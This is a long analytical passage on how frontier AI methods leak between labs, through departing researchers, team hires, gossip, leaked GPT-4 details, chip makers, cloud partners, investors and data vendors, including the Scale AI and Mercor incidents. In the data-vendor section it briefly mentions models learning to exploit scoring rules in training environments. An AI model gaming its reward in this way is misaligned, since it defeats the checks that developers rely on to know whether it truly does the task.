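The table combines Zeki's figures on arrivals with retention figures that the venture capital firm SignalFire published in 2025. For Anthropic, retention means the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

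| | Still there after two years | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Even at Anthropic, a fifth of these recruits had left within two years, and at OpenAI a third had. The retention figures are old, and SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) contains no new ones for individual labs. The arrivals column partly reflects how fast each lab is growing. But DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way, from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

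Zeki's figures don't support its further claim that DeepMind is losing expertise in language and multimodal models on balance. Specialists in these models made up 19.2% of the people who left and only 15.6% of those who joined, but if about two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind still gained more of these specialists than it lost.

In 2025, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to SignalFire's data in Fortune (2025). SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected when a fashionable start-up recruits from a larger, older lab. Cat Wu, who was in charge of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, moved in the opposite direction, joining OpenAI in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public (dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle*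 (2026)).

Current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for leaving: pay at rival labs, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, points out that the departures also coincided with DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing. Much else changed at the time, so the timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the departures. If they did, DeepMind kept some methods out of print but lost people who knew those methods to its competitors.

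### Teams and founders

When a whole team leaves together, the new company gets people who already know different parts of the same system and are used to working with one another. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. They included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, first author of the scaling laws paper. One outside guess is that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after it started. Meta, which had far more money and the published paper, released its copy of GPT-3 in May 2022. The guess may be off by some months, but Anthropic hardly had to rediscover what its founders had done a year earlier.

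Meta tried to build such a team person by person in the summer of 2025, for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself, to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that Meta hired two engineers for each one who left over the year to August 2025. These figures don't measure how much the recruits improved Meta's models.

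Another way to get a team is to hire a start-up's main people and license its technology, leaving the start-up in existence. The licence lets the buyer use the technology legally, and the people who built it can explain it. Google did this in 2024 with the chatbot company Character.AI, for $2.7 billion, partly to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to work on its Gemini models (Ammon News' *AI researchers continue to leave Google for its rivals* (2026)). Shazeer had left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot he had helped develop. He became co-leader of Gemini but left again in June 2026, less than two years after his return, this time for OpenAI, a direct competitor. Google kept the licence, but Shazeer took with him his knowledge of how it builds Gemini.

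Microsoft made a similar arrangement in 2024 with the start-up Inflection, whose leaders took over Microsoft's AI division. John Langford, who ran a Microsoft research group that later became part of the division, left in 2026. He complained that the philosophy of its "ex-Inflection leadership" was "scaling, and aggressively not research" (Mint's *Who is John Langford?*). Microsoft has not responded publicly, so we have only his account. It suggests that a hired team brings its convictions as well as its methods, and that these can displace what the host already knew.

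Other researchers leave to start their own companies. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research companies in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Former OpenAI leaders founded two of the best known. Ilya Sutskever, who had been chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, who had been technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, left to start a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion at the start. DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 after 27 years at Google to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues.

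These companies do not necessarily spread a lab's methods. Many of the founders left because they wanted to try something different, and fewer than 35% of the 29 companies had released a commercial product. Thinking Machines is a partial exception because it sells a service for adapting AI models, which lets customers benefit from its founders' post-training experience without hiring them.

### Researchers who go home

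Know-how stays in a region if the people who have it stay. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, found that knowledge about chips remained local only in certain regions, where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away. Korea and Taiwan brought know-how home by persuading emigrants to return. Taiwan built a science park at Hsinchu with bilingual schooling for engineers' children, and the park's Silicon Valley office helped recruit the engineers. By 1998, returnees from the United States had founded 109 of the park's 222 Taiwanese companies, according to Song and colleagues. Most had gone to America as students and stayed because there was no suitable work at home, so they returned only when there was.

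Chinese companies can now offer suitable work in AI, and they have put some returnees in charge of whole divisions. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes several cases. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in February 2025. He took over Seed, the division that develops ByteDance's models, and helped reorganise it. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI on programs that carry out tasks on the web. He moved to Tencent in December 2025 as its chief AI scientist, and by July 2026 he was running all its work on large models. Someone in such a post can be useful without repeating any secrets, by drawing on experience to decide which projects get the chips and which ones to stop.

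A few prominent cases do not show how many researchers return or how many stay abroad. Recruits also sometimes leave. Pang Tianyu joined Tencent from a laboratory in Singapore in February 2026 and had reportedly left within nine months.

### What a new employer may be unable to use

Frontier labs divide the work of building a model among many people, and even GPT-3 had a core team of about 25. Someone who designs rewards for reasoning training may know little about how the lab cleans its text, and a data expert may never have dealt with a failing training run. A lab trying to catch up that hires one of these people gets one part of the method and has to guess at the rest or hire again. Leading labs can reduce the harm from each departure through compartmentalization, which means letting people see only what their own work requires, but this makes it harder for colleagues to help one another.

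The new employer also needs the resources to use the knowledge. Samsung gained so much from its American engineers partly because it spent heavily on its own research (12.6% of sales in 1987) and employed 966 researchers who could learn from them. In AI, the equivalent resource is compute. Tools matter too, because a researcher leaves behind the software the old lab wrote for testing ideas and training models. Someone used to Google's own chips will have to relearn many practical details on Nvidia's.

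A researcher's memory of the best settings soon goes out of date, but the ability to diagnose a bad training run may last for years. A non-compete of six or twelve months would therefore make some of the researcher's remembered results obsolete while leaving most of their judgment intact.

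## What gets out through talks, interviews and private conversation?

A researcher can pass on a remembered result without changing jobs. This can happen on a podcast, in answer to a question after a talk, or over dinner with a friend from another lab. It is usually something short, such as a number, the name of a technique, or the news that a lab tried something and it worked.

### What a hint is worth

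An invented example shows how much work a few words can save. Suppose a follower wants a model that is better at mathematics and has a list of ten candidate techniques, only one of which works. Checking each takes one test run, and the follower has no reason to prefer any of them. The right one is equally likely to come first, second or tenth, so the average number of runs is

(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5

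Now suppose an engineer from the leading lab accidentally reveals which technique the lab uses. The follower then needs only one run to confirm it, saving an average of 4.5 runs, or 82% of the runs it would otherwise need. If each run costs $2 million, the follower saves an average of $9 million.

A hint can be unreliable and still be useful. If it is right with probability p, a follower who tries the named technique first needs on average

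p × 1 + (1 − p) × 6 = 6 − 5p

runs. The 6 is the cost of a wrong hint: one wasted run, then an average of five more to search the other nine techniques. A hint that is right half the time brings the average down to 3.5 runs. Learning that five of the ten have failed elsewhere brings it down to 3, without anybody naming the one that works.

This example is simpler than a real search. A follower with enough chips can test all ten at once, in which case the hint saves money but no time. But a technique may need weeks of adjustment before it works, and a follower who knows it worked elsewhere will keep trying when another might give up after one bad run. The example also assumes that the follower can afford a test run and knows how to do one properly.

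### Where people talk

A conference speaker who keeps to approved slides still has to take questions, and the conversation continues at poster sessions and dinners, where people are less careful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. This makes them easy targets for elicitation, the intelligence term for steering a friendly conversation so that the other person gives away information without noticing. Elicitation also works online, in technical forums and group chats.

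Podcasts can carry inside information to a large audience. Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, described life inside the company on a podcast called Relentless, and by the following week he no longer worked there, according to IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*. The headline's claim that the podcast cost him his job is unconfirmed. Wayt and Holmes, in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers*, thought the interview notable because AI start-ups seldom discuss the problems they have building products that automate office work, or the awkward moments when they test them on their own staff. xAI's Macrohard project was meant to produce an agent that could do anything an office worker does, and the company reportedly paused it in March 2026 (Fortune (2026)). The interview may have given rivals an idea of xAI's direction and difficulties,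 but there is no public sign that any of them used it.

A researcher can reveal information on social media just by confirming someone else's guess. Job advertisements can show what a lab plans to work on, because the lab has to name the skills it wants, but they seldom reveal a method.

Private conversation is much harder to study. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one of the few first-hand accounts. Buck Shlegeris, who drafted it, says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, since some companies keep close track of rumours about their competitors. The researchers he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employer would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets.

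Researchers from rival labs around San Francisco also go to the same parties, and some share houses. A housemate can overhear a call or see a screen without meaning to spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which security testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts. But sensitive information could be many things besides a research method, so the figure doesn't measure how often methods leak.

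### The reports on GPT-4

OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's design, but within four months of the model's release in March 2023, anyone could read alleged details of it online.

According to AI Archive's *Got You*, George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, said in a podcast interview that June that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, the design with specialist parts that DeepSeek later used for V3. Hotz said it had eight experts, each with 220 billion parameters, or weights. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming tool PyTorch who was then at Meta, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". He guessed that people passed such information around but "no one wants to say it out loud", quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). The rumour had apparently reached at least one senior engineer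 at a rival before Hotz made it public.

The newsletter SemiAnalysis published much more in July. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) said they had gathered information from many sources. According to The Decoder's summary, they reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts, two of which are active at a time. They put the training text at about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the training cost at around $63 million.

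The full article was for paying subscribers, but the details were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin by the next day. LongPort, a Chinese investor site, had also published a summary by then, *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023). Its headline, at least in English, puts GPT-4 at 18 trillion parameters, ten times the newsletter's figure.

The two accounts roughly agree on the total size, since eight experts of 220 billion parameters make 1.76 trillion and the newsletter's 16 experts of 111 billion make 1.78 trillion. They disagree about the number of experts, so at least one is wrong about that, and the totals may match only because both accounts come from the same source. OpenAI made no statement. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's developer conference that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplied the chips,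 so he may have known, or he may have been repeating the published figure.

Patel and Wong based part of their argument that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts on its speed and price. They reasoned that a chatbot has to produce up to 33 tokens a second to keep up with a fast reader, and that for each token the chips must read from memory every parameter the model uses. If a model used a trillion parameters for each token, at two bytes per parameter, the chips would have to read 67 terabytes a second. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the newest at the time, can read about 27. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. A model of more than a trillion parameters could do this only if it used a fraction of them for each token.

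But customers can't see how large a model is. A much smaller model of the ordinary kind could have had the same speed and price, so the deduction works only for someone who already believes the rumour about the size.

There is no good evidence that a follower acted on these reports. The idea of a mixture of experts was almost 30 years old, and Google had published a large language model built that way. The reports added the news that the leading lab had relied on it for its main product. Like the hint in the example above, this picked out one option from a list that everyone already had. DeepSeek and others later chose the same design, but published research could have led them to it. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI's solution could be replicated, and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to have equally good models before long.

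### The rumours before o1

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems and was considered a possible breakthrough by some staff. In July 2024 Reuters described a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. The reports proved broadly right when OpenAI released o1-preview that September. Buck and Anders treat Q* as an earlier stage of the same work. On that view, OpenAI had kept the work secret for at least ten months.

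The press had a name and a direction but not the method, so outsiders guessed. Many expected some form of search, because the name resembled A*, a well-known search procedure. Lecture slides from the Princeton NLP research group go through the speculation about o1 and then give the later answer, "Just RL!", meaning reinforcement learning without the elaborate additions. A wrong hint wastes only one run in the invented example, but in practice it can lead a team to spend months building a search system before giving up.

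Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about its approach. This is also gossip, but if it is true, even well-connected rivals had not learned the method from ten months of rumours. Yet two rivals had reasoning models within months of the product's release. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* calls DeepSeek's R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". Moonshot AI presented its model, Kimi k1.5, at the same time, also without tree search or grading each step.

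The Chinchilla finding may be a better example of a method that spread early. Buck and Anders report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew it before DeepMind published it, but they don't explain how. Both labs employed people who had worked on scaling laws and could have found it themselves, or somebody may have told them.

### How far ahead are insiders?

Shlegeris also tried to quantify how much more lab employees know than outsiders. He compared working at a frontier lab, with the private information an employee normally gets, to knowing today everything he would know some number of months from now, including rumours. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful at 2.5 months.

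This is Shlegeris's own judgment, and he isn't very sure of it. He found it similar to the median view of the AI company staff he had asked, but would like a proper survey. He is also unusually well connected, so an outsider who doesn't regularly talk to lab researchers would presumably gain more from working at a lab. An employee sees mainly one company's secrets, and not all of those. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a researcher like him and the company's chief executive.

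The estimate covers information that helps make AI safe, but a follower trying to copy a model wants different information. Shlegeris ranks knowledge of how labs train models to behave well first, early knowledge of new models' abilities second, and algorithms and architecture last. He considers secret training data mixtures unimportant for his purpose, but they may be very important to a follower, as the comparison between Gopher and its later imitators suggests. The estimate of 2.5 months therefore probably understates the value of inside access for replication.

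He argues that labs have few technical secrets, since openly released models are not far behind the best closed ones despite less compute and worse data. But the post acknowledges that many developers of open models probably trained them on the answers of stronger models, so the open models may be further behind in methods than in performance.

Insiders' lead also changes over time. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. Competition has since made such a long delay hard to sustain. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after it started using the model internally. Shlegeris expects insiders' lead to shrink further in the near term. It could grow again if one lab's AI systems speed up its research so much that it no longer needs to release its best models to stay ahead. A two-month lead would then also represent more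 progress than it does today.

### Why rules on speaking are hard to enforce

Labs can control some public statements by requiring approval for interviews, reviewing talks and papers, and setting rules for social media. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such reviews only at the fourth of their five levels of protection, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state intelligence services. Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover methods come at the first level, and security training at the second. Training may be the most useful of these measures, because it can reach people who don't realise they are giving anything away, and the specialists RAND consulted worried about human sources more than any other threat.

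None of this does much about private conversation, which usually leaves no record. By the time a rumour appears in a newsletter, it may have passed through several people, some of whom work at other companies and have no obligation to the lab it came from. If the lab finds the person who talked, dismissing them may be a mistake, since a rival can then hire them and learn far more than they gave away. Labs also have mixed motives, because they want to hear about their competitors. Researchers who never share anything will probably hear less in return, so a lab that silenced its staff would learn less about its rivals.

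## What do chip makers, cloud providers and investors learn?

A lab can forbid its staff to discuss their work with rivals, but it has to discuss some of that work with the companies that provide its chips, data centres and money. Many of these companies also serve the lab's competitors or own shares in them, and some build models of their own. Public evidence shows that they receive a good deal of know-how under contract, but not that any of them has passed one lab's methods on to another.

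### Chip makers

A chip maker's engineers often help large customers make their training programs run faster on its chips. To do this, they need to know which calculations the program performs, how large they are, how the program divides them among the chips, and where chips sit idle. They don't need the training text or the rules for rewarding good answers.

Even so, these details reveal much of a model's design. Suppose a lab hands over only a record of timings, and it shows that each of the model's 100 layers multiplies its input by two grids of 10,000 by 40,000 numbers. The engineers can work out that the grids contain

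2 × 10,000 × 40,000 × 100 = 80 billion

weights. A customer who sees only the model's answers can't do this calculation, which is why outsiders had to argue about GPT-4's size from its speed and price.

Some of what the engineers learn can reach other customers through software. Programmers usually use the chip maker's libraries of ready-made routines for common tasks, such as multiplying grids of numbers or moving data between chips. If an engineer helping one lab finds a faster way to do one of these tasks, the chip maker can add it to the library, and every customer gets it with the next update. The chip maker has good reason to do this, because faster software makes its chips more attractive.

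Suppliers spread their own know-how through public software tools. Several followers used Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed to build their answers to GPT-3. But a library's code doesn't show whether an improvement began with the supplier or with a customer.

A lab that helps design a new chip has to reveal more about its plans, because the chip must suit models the lab will train years later. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip division, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, says a participant in one partnership estimated that joint chip design had given the cloud company more performance for its money. Other customers who rent the finished chips can benefit from the lab's advice without seeing it.

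### Nvidia's work with DeepSeek

The best-known accusation against a chip maker is that Nvidia helped DeepSeek, a follower. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about records the committee had obtained from Nvidia (House Select Committee on the CCP (2026)). He claimed that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The chip was the H800, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and Moolenaar argued that Nvidia's help had undermined those limits.

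The quotations support less than he claimed. He wrote that Nvidia had enabled DeepSeek to improve R1 dramatically, but the figure he quoted, 2.788 million chip-hours, is for V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. That figure and the phrase about co-design also appear in DeepSeek's published report on V3, where they describe DeepSeek's own work, so Nvidia's staff may simply have been repeating the report. Moolenaar's other quotations concern Nvidia's proposal to offer DeepSeek's model as a ready-to-run product and Nvidia's use of R1 to write code for its own chips, in which case Nvidia was learning from DeepSeek.

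Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's explanation that the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and "improve NVIDIA's products". The flywheel is the idea that more developers using Nvidia's chips leads to better software for them, which attracts more developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips. Moolenaar disagreed and cited reports that Chinese military bodies had since begun to use DeepSeek's models. But he accepted that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company when Nvidia worked with it and was not on any American blacklist.

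If Moolenaar is right, Nvidia gave DeepSeek valuable help with its chips, but he identified no technique that came from an American lab. Nvidia engineers who had spent years tuning American labs' programs would have brought that experience to any later customer, but nobody has shown how much of it DeepSeek received.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon see more of what AI developers do. In September 2026, it confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. The purchase may let Nvidia see information that outsiders can't, including which models business customers try and abandon, and what they store privately on the site. Anyone can already study the public models.

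Hugging Face had reportedly refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Fortune reports that the founders wanted to stay independent, and the money would have made Nvidia the company's largest minority shareholder. Competing chip makers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had also invested in Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

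Huang has promised that the site will stay open to every developer's models, keep supporting rival chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. These promises protect customers' freedom to choose, but he didn't say in his announcement which Nvidia employees, if any, may look at customers' private models and data.

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out chips in its own data centres. It has to know how many chips a lab is using and for how long, but it doesn't have to read the lab's programs or data. That is already enough to estimate the size of a training run:

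Q = N · s · U · t

N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each could theoretically perform per second, U is the share of that speed the lab achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds. If 10,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, Q is about 3.5 × 10²⁵. The provider knows N, s and t but not U, though published values suggest that a guess of 40% would seldom be wrong by more than a factor of two. It can therefore tell roughly how much compute is going into a model months before the lab announces it, but not how the lab is training it.

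The largest providers learn far more, because they are also investors and business partners. For their 2025 report, FTC staff used legal powers to demand internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024, so the findings predate most of the work on reasoning models. The staff also anonymised or blacked out many details, so readers often learn only that "at least one" company did something.

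The documents showed that the partnerships gave cloud companies direct access to the specifications of advanced models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two might share. According to another internal document, a partnership would teach the cloud company "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models" sooner than if it waited for its own models to mature. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until it had a competitive model of its own.

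People carried much of this knowledge. At least one partnership allowed employees to join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology, which fits what Collins found among laser builders. At least one cloud company could also use answers from its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

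Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own models, so anything a lab shares with them reaches a competitor. The FTC report is good evidence that the labs shared methods with their partners, but it doesn't measure how much the partners' own models improved as a result. Some partners may have made little use of what they received. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to pay twice to develop such models, since the company had already invested in a lab that was developing them. The FTC staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

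Cloud companies also sell access to many developers' models through their own platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock. This shows them which models customers prefer, including models from labs they have no partnership with. It helps them decide what kind of model to build more than how to build it. Labs and cloud companies can depend heavily on each other. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue through cloud companies in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its stock market listing that these companies compete with it and have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

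### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft's rights are the broadest that any partner has made public. In 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the people, computing power, data and legal rights to continue the work alone. The two companies have since renegotiated, and under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April, it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" until 2032. It also keeps a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

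Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. As the news site PPC Land points out, OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other cloud providers and technology partners, so more companies could gain legal access to its technology.

Research methods matter more than finished products for the spread of know-how, but Microsoft's current rights to OpenAI's methods are unclear. Under the companies' previous agreement, from October 2025, Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods used to develop models had a separate time limit. They would last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The April announcement doesn't mention this clause, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the clause still applies.

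### Investors

Investors have to judge whether a lab is worth its price, so they may see its accounts, forecasts and plans for new products. They seldom need a training recipe, and most couldn't use one. But if a lab plans to triple its spending on one kind of training, a well-informed reader may guess that the early results were good, and such hints save time for labs that are trying to catch up.

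Directors usually see more than other investors because they approve budgets and supervise strategy. FTC staff noted that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for over three years. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board. It gave up that seat in 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, but continued to receive information from OpenAI. At least one partnership in the FTC study contractually required the lab to share financial and performance data, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

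Anthropic has limited its partners' formal power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can generally choose most of the company's directors. But an investor without a vote can still receive confidential information, so these rules do more to protect Anthropic's independence than to keep its secrets.

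The same companies have ties to several competing labs. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the filing, and it also has a $50 billion cloud agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over that agreement (Quartz, 2026). Google owns part of Anthropic, and its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, is also an investor in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Such a company could use what it learned from one lab to help another, but it would risk losing the trust of both. Owning shares in two rivals is not evidence that a company has done this.

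In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked its investors not to fund five rival companies, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later denied that there was a general ban. He said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor. This narrower rule deals more directly with leaks, because investors can fund several labs as long as they don't receive inside information from one while actively involved in another.

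### Contracts, walls and encryption

Labs can use confidentiality agreements to bar partners from using the labs' information for other customers. These agreements work best for recorded information, such as documents and code. They work less well for what people learn from experience, which is also true when researchers leave for a rival. An engineer who has seen one lab solve a problem with thousands of chips will probably try the same solution first with the next customer.

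A partner can also limit how information spreads internally, for instance by separating the engineers who support outside labs from the team that develops its own models. But the same senior executives may oversee both groups. Outsiders can rarely check how well the separation works, because the companies hold the records of who saw what.

Encryption reduces how much a lab has to trust its cloud provider. In confidential computing, the processor keeps data encrypted in memory, so the machine's owner can't read it while a program is running. This can protect a lab's weights and code from the provider's staff. It doesn't hide the number of chips or the length of the run, and it doesn't protect against an engineer whom the lab has invited in to help.

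The lab can give that engineer a simplified test program, with calculations of the right size but no real data or reward rules. The engineer can then speed up the calculations without learning most of the recipe, but can't help with problems that appear only in the real training run.

A lab that uses several suppliers depends less on any one of them, but more outsiders then know something about its work. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and has committed to spend at least $269 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft by 2036.

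## What do data suppliers and outside evaluators learn from several labs at once?

Chip makers and cloud providers can see how large a training run is and how it uses the hardware. Human data vendors, which supply training material made by people, see what a lab wants its model to learn and where the model still fails. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and other faults, also see the failures. Data vendors and evaluators often work for several competing labs, so one break-in or careless employee can expose more than one lab's plans.

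### What a data vendor receives

Vendors once relied mainly on large numbers of low-paid workers to label images and text. They now also employ historians and scientists, some with doctorates, and a single annotation can cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). To get useful work from these experts, a lab has to explain the task, show them good and bad answers, and provide a scoring guide. Labs often also share proprietary data and unreleased products.

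An invented example shows how much a scoring guide can give away. Suppose a lab wants its model to review contracts and sends a vendor these rules for the lawyers who will grade the answers:

| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds two clauses, 60 pages apart, that contradict each other | +3 |
| Says which points it is unsure of | +2 |
| Runs to more than one page | −1 |
| Cites a court case that does not exist | −4 |

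A short answer that finds the contradiction but invents a case scores 3 − 4 = −1, while one that misses the contradiction but states what is uncertain scores +2. A rival could infer from these scores that the lab is preparing a legal product, and that its model can probably read long documents but still makes up cases. The rival could also see how the lab weighs insight against reliability, which may have taken months of complaints and experiments to settle.

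The rival could use the guide immediately, because the training method DeepSeek published for R1 needs a reward for each answer and the guide supplies one. The rival would still have to find out how much legal material to mix with other training material, how long to train, and whether the training helps.

Vendors increasingly build training environments too, simulated workplaces where a model practises a task. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a lab might improve its model's slides. The vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write the scoring guide. The model then makes many presentations in the copy, and training rewards the better ones. For programming, vendors buy companies' old code and the record of its bugs and repairs. The lab gives the model the code from before a repair and checks whether the model can fix it.

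A vendor that builds an environment for a lab knows it at least as well as the lab does. Even if the vendor keeps all the lab's files secret, it can build a better environment for the next customer, because its staff remember which tasks were too easy and which scoring rules the model learned to exploit. It may also learn what worked. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), developers have begun to test bought data by training with and without it, and to blacklist vendors with messy data. A repeat order therefore suggests to the vendor that its data helped, which a rival could not learn from the contract guide.

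### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a vendor whose customers included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence unit and took a few employees with him. Meta's shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Wang and his colleagues could still bring Meta what they remembered of other customers' projects.

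Five people told Reuters that those customers worried a competitor would learn their research priorities and technical plans. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of its revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025, but now planned to leave. Microsoft and xAI were also backing away, and Handshake, a competing vendor, claimed that demand for its services had tripled overnight.

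OpenAI confirmed within days that it was phasing out Scale, although its finance chief had just said the work would continue. According to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), a company spokesperson said the withdrawal had begun before the deal because OpenAI needed more specialised data. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. So fear of Meta explains only part of why customers left Scale, and nobody has shown publicly that Meta obtained a rival's method through Scale.

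A similar conflict may be developing in China. Huxiu reports that Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop models, were in talks to invest in UniPat, a data vendor less than a year old. UniPat's founder previously trained models and prepared training material for Alibaba's Qwen. If UniPat also sells to competitors of Alibaba and Tencent, those customers will have the same reason to worry as Scale's did.

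### Open documents at Scale and a break-in at Mercor

Later in June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents were marked confidential. The files included manuals on how contractors should correct weaknesses in Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing. There is no public sign that a competitor read the files.

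Mercor, a vendor that OpenAI had increasingly used instead of Scale, had a more serious problem in March 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting programs to AI models. The code, which was meant to collect login details, was online for only hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed that it was among thousands of affected companies (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

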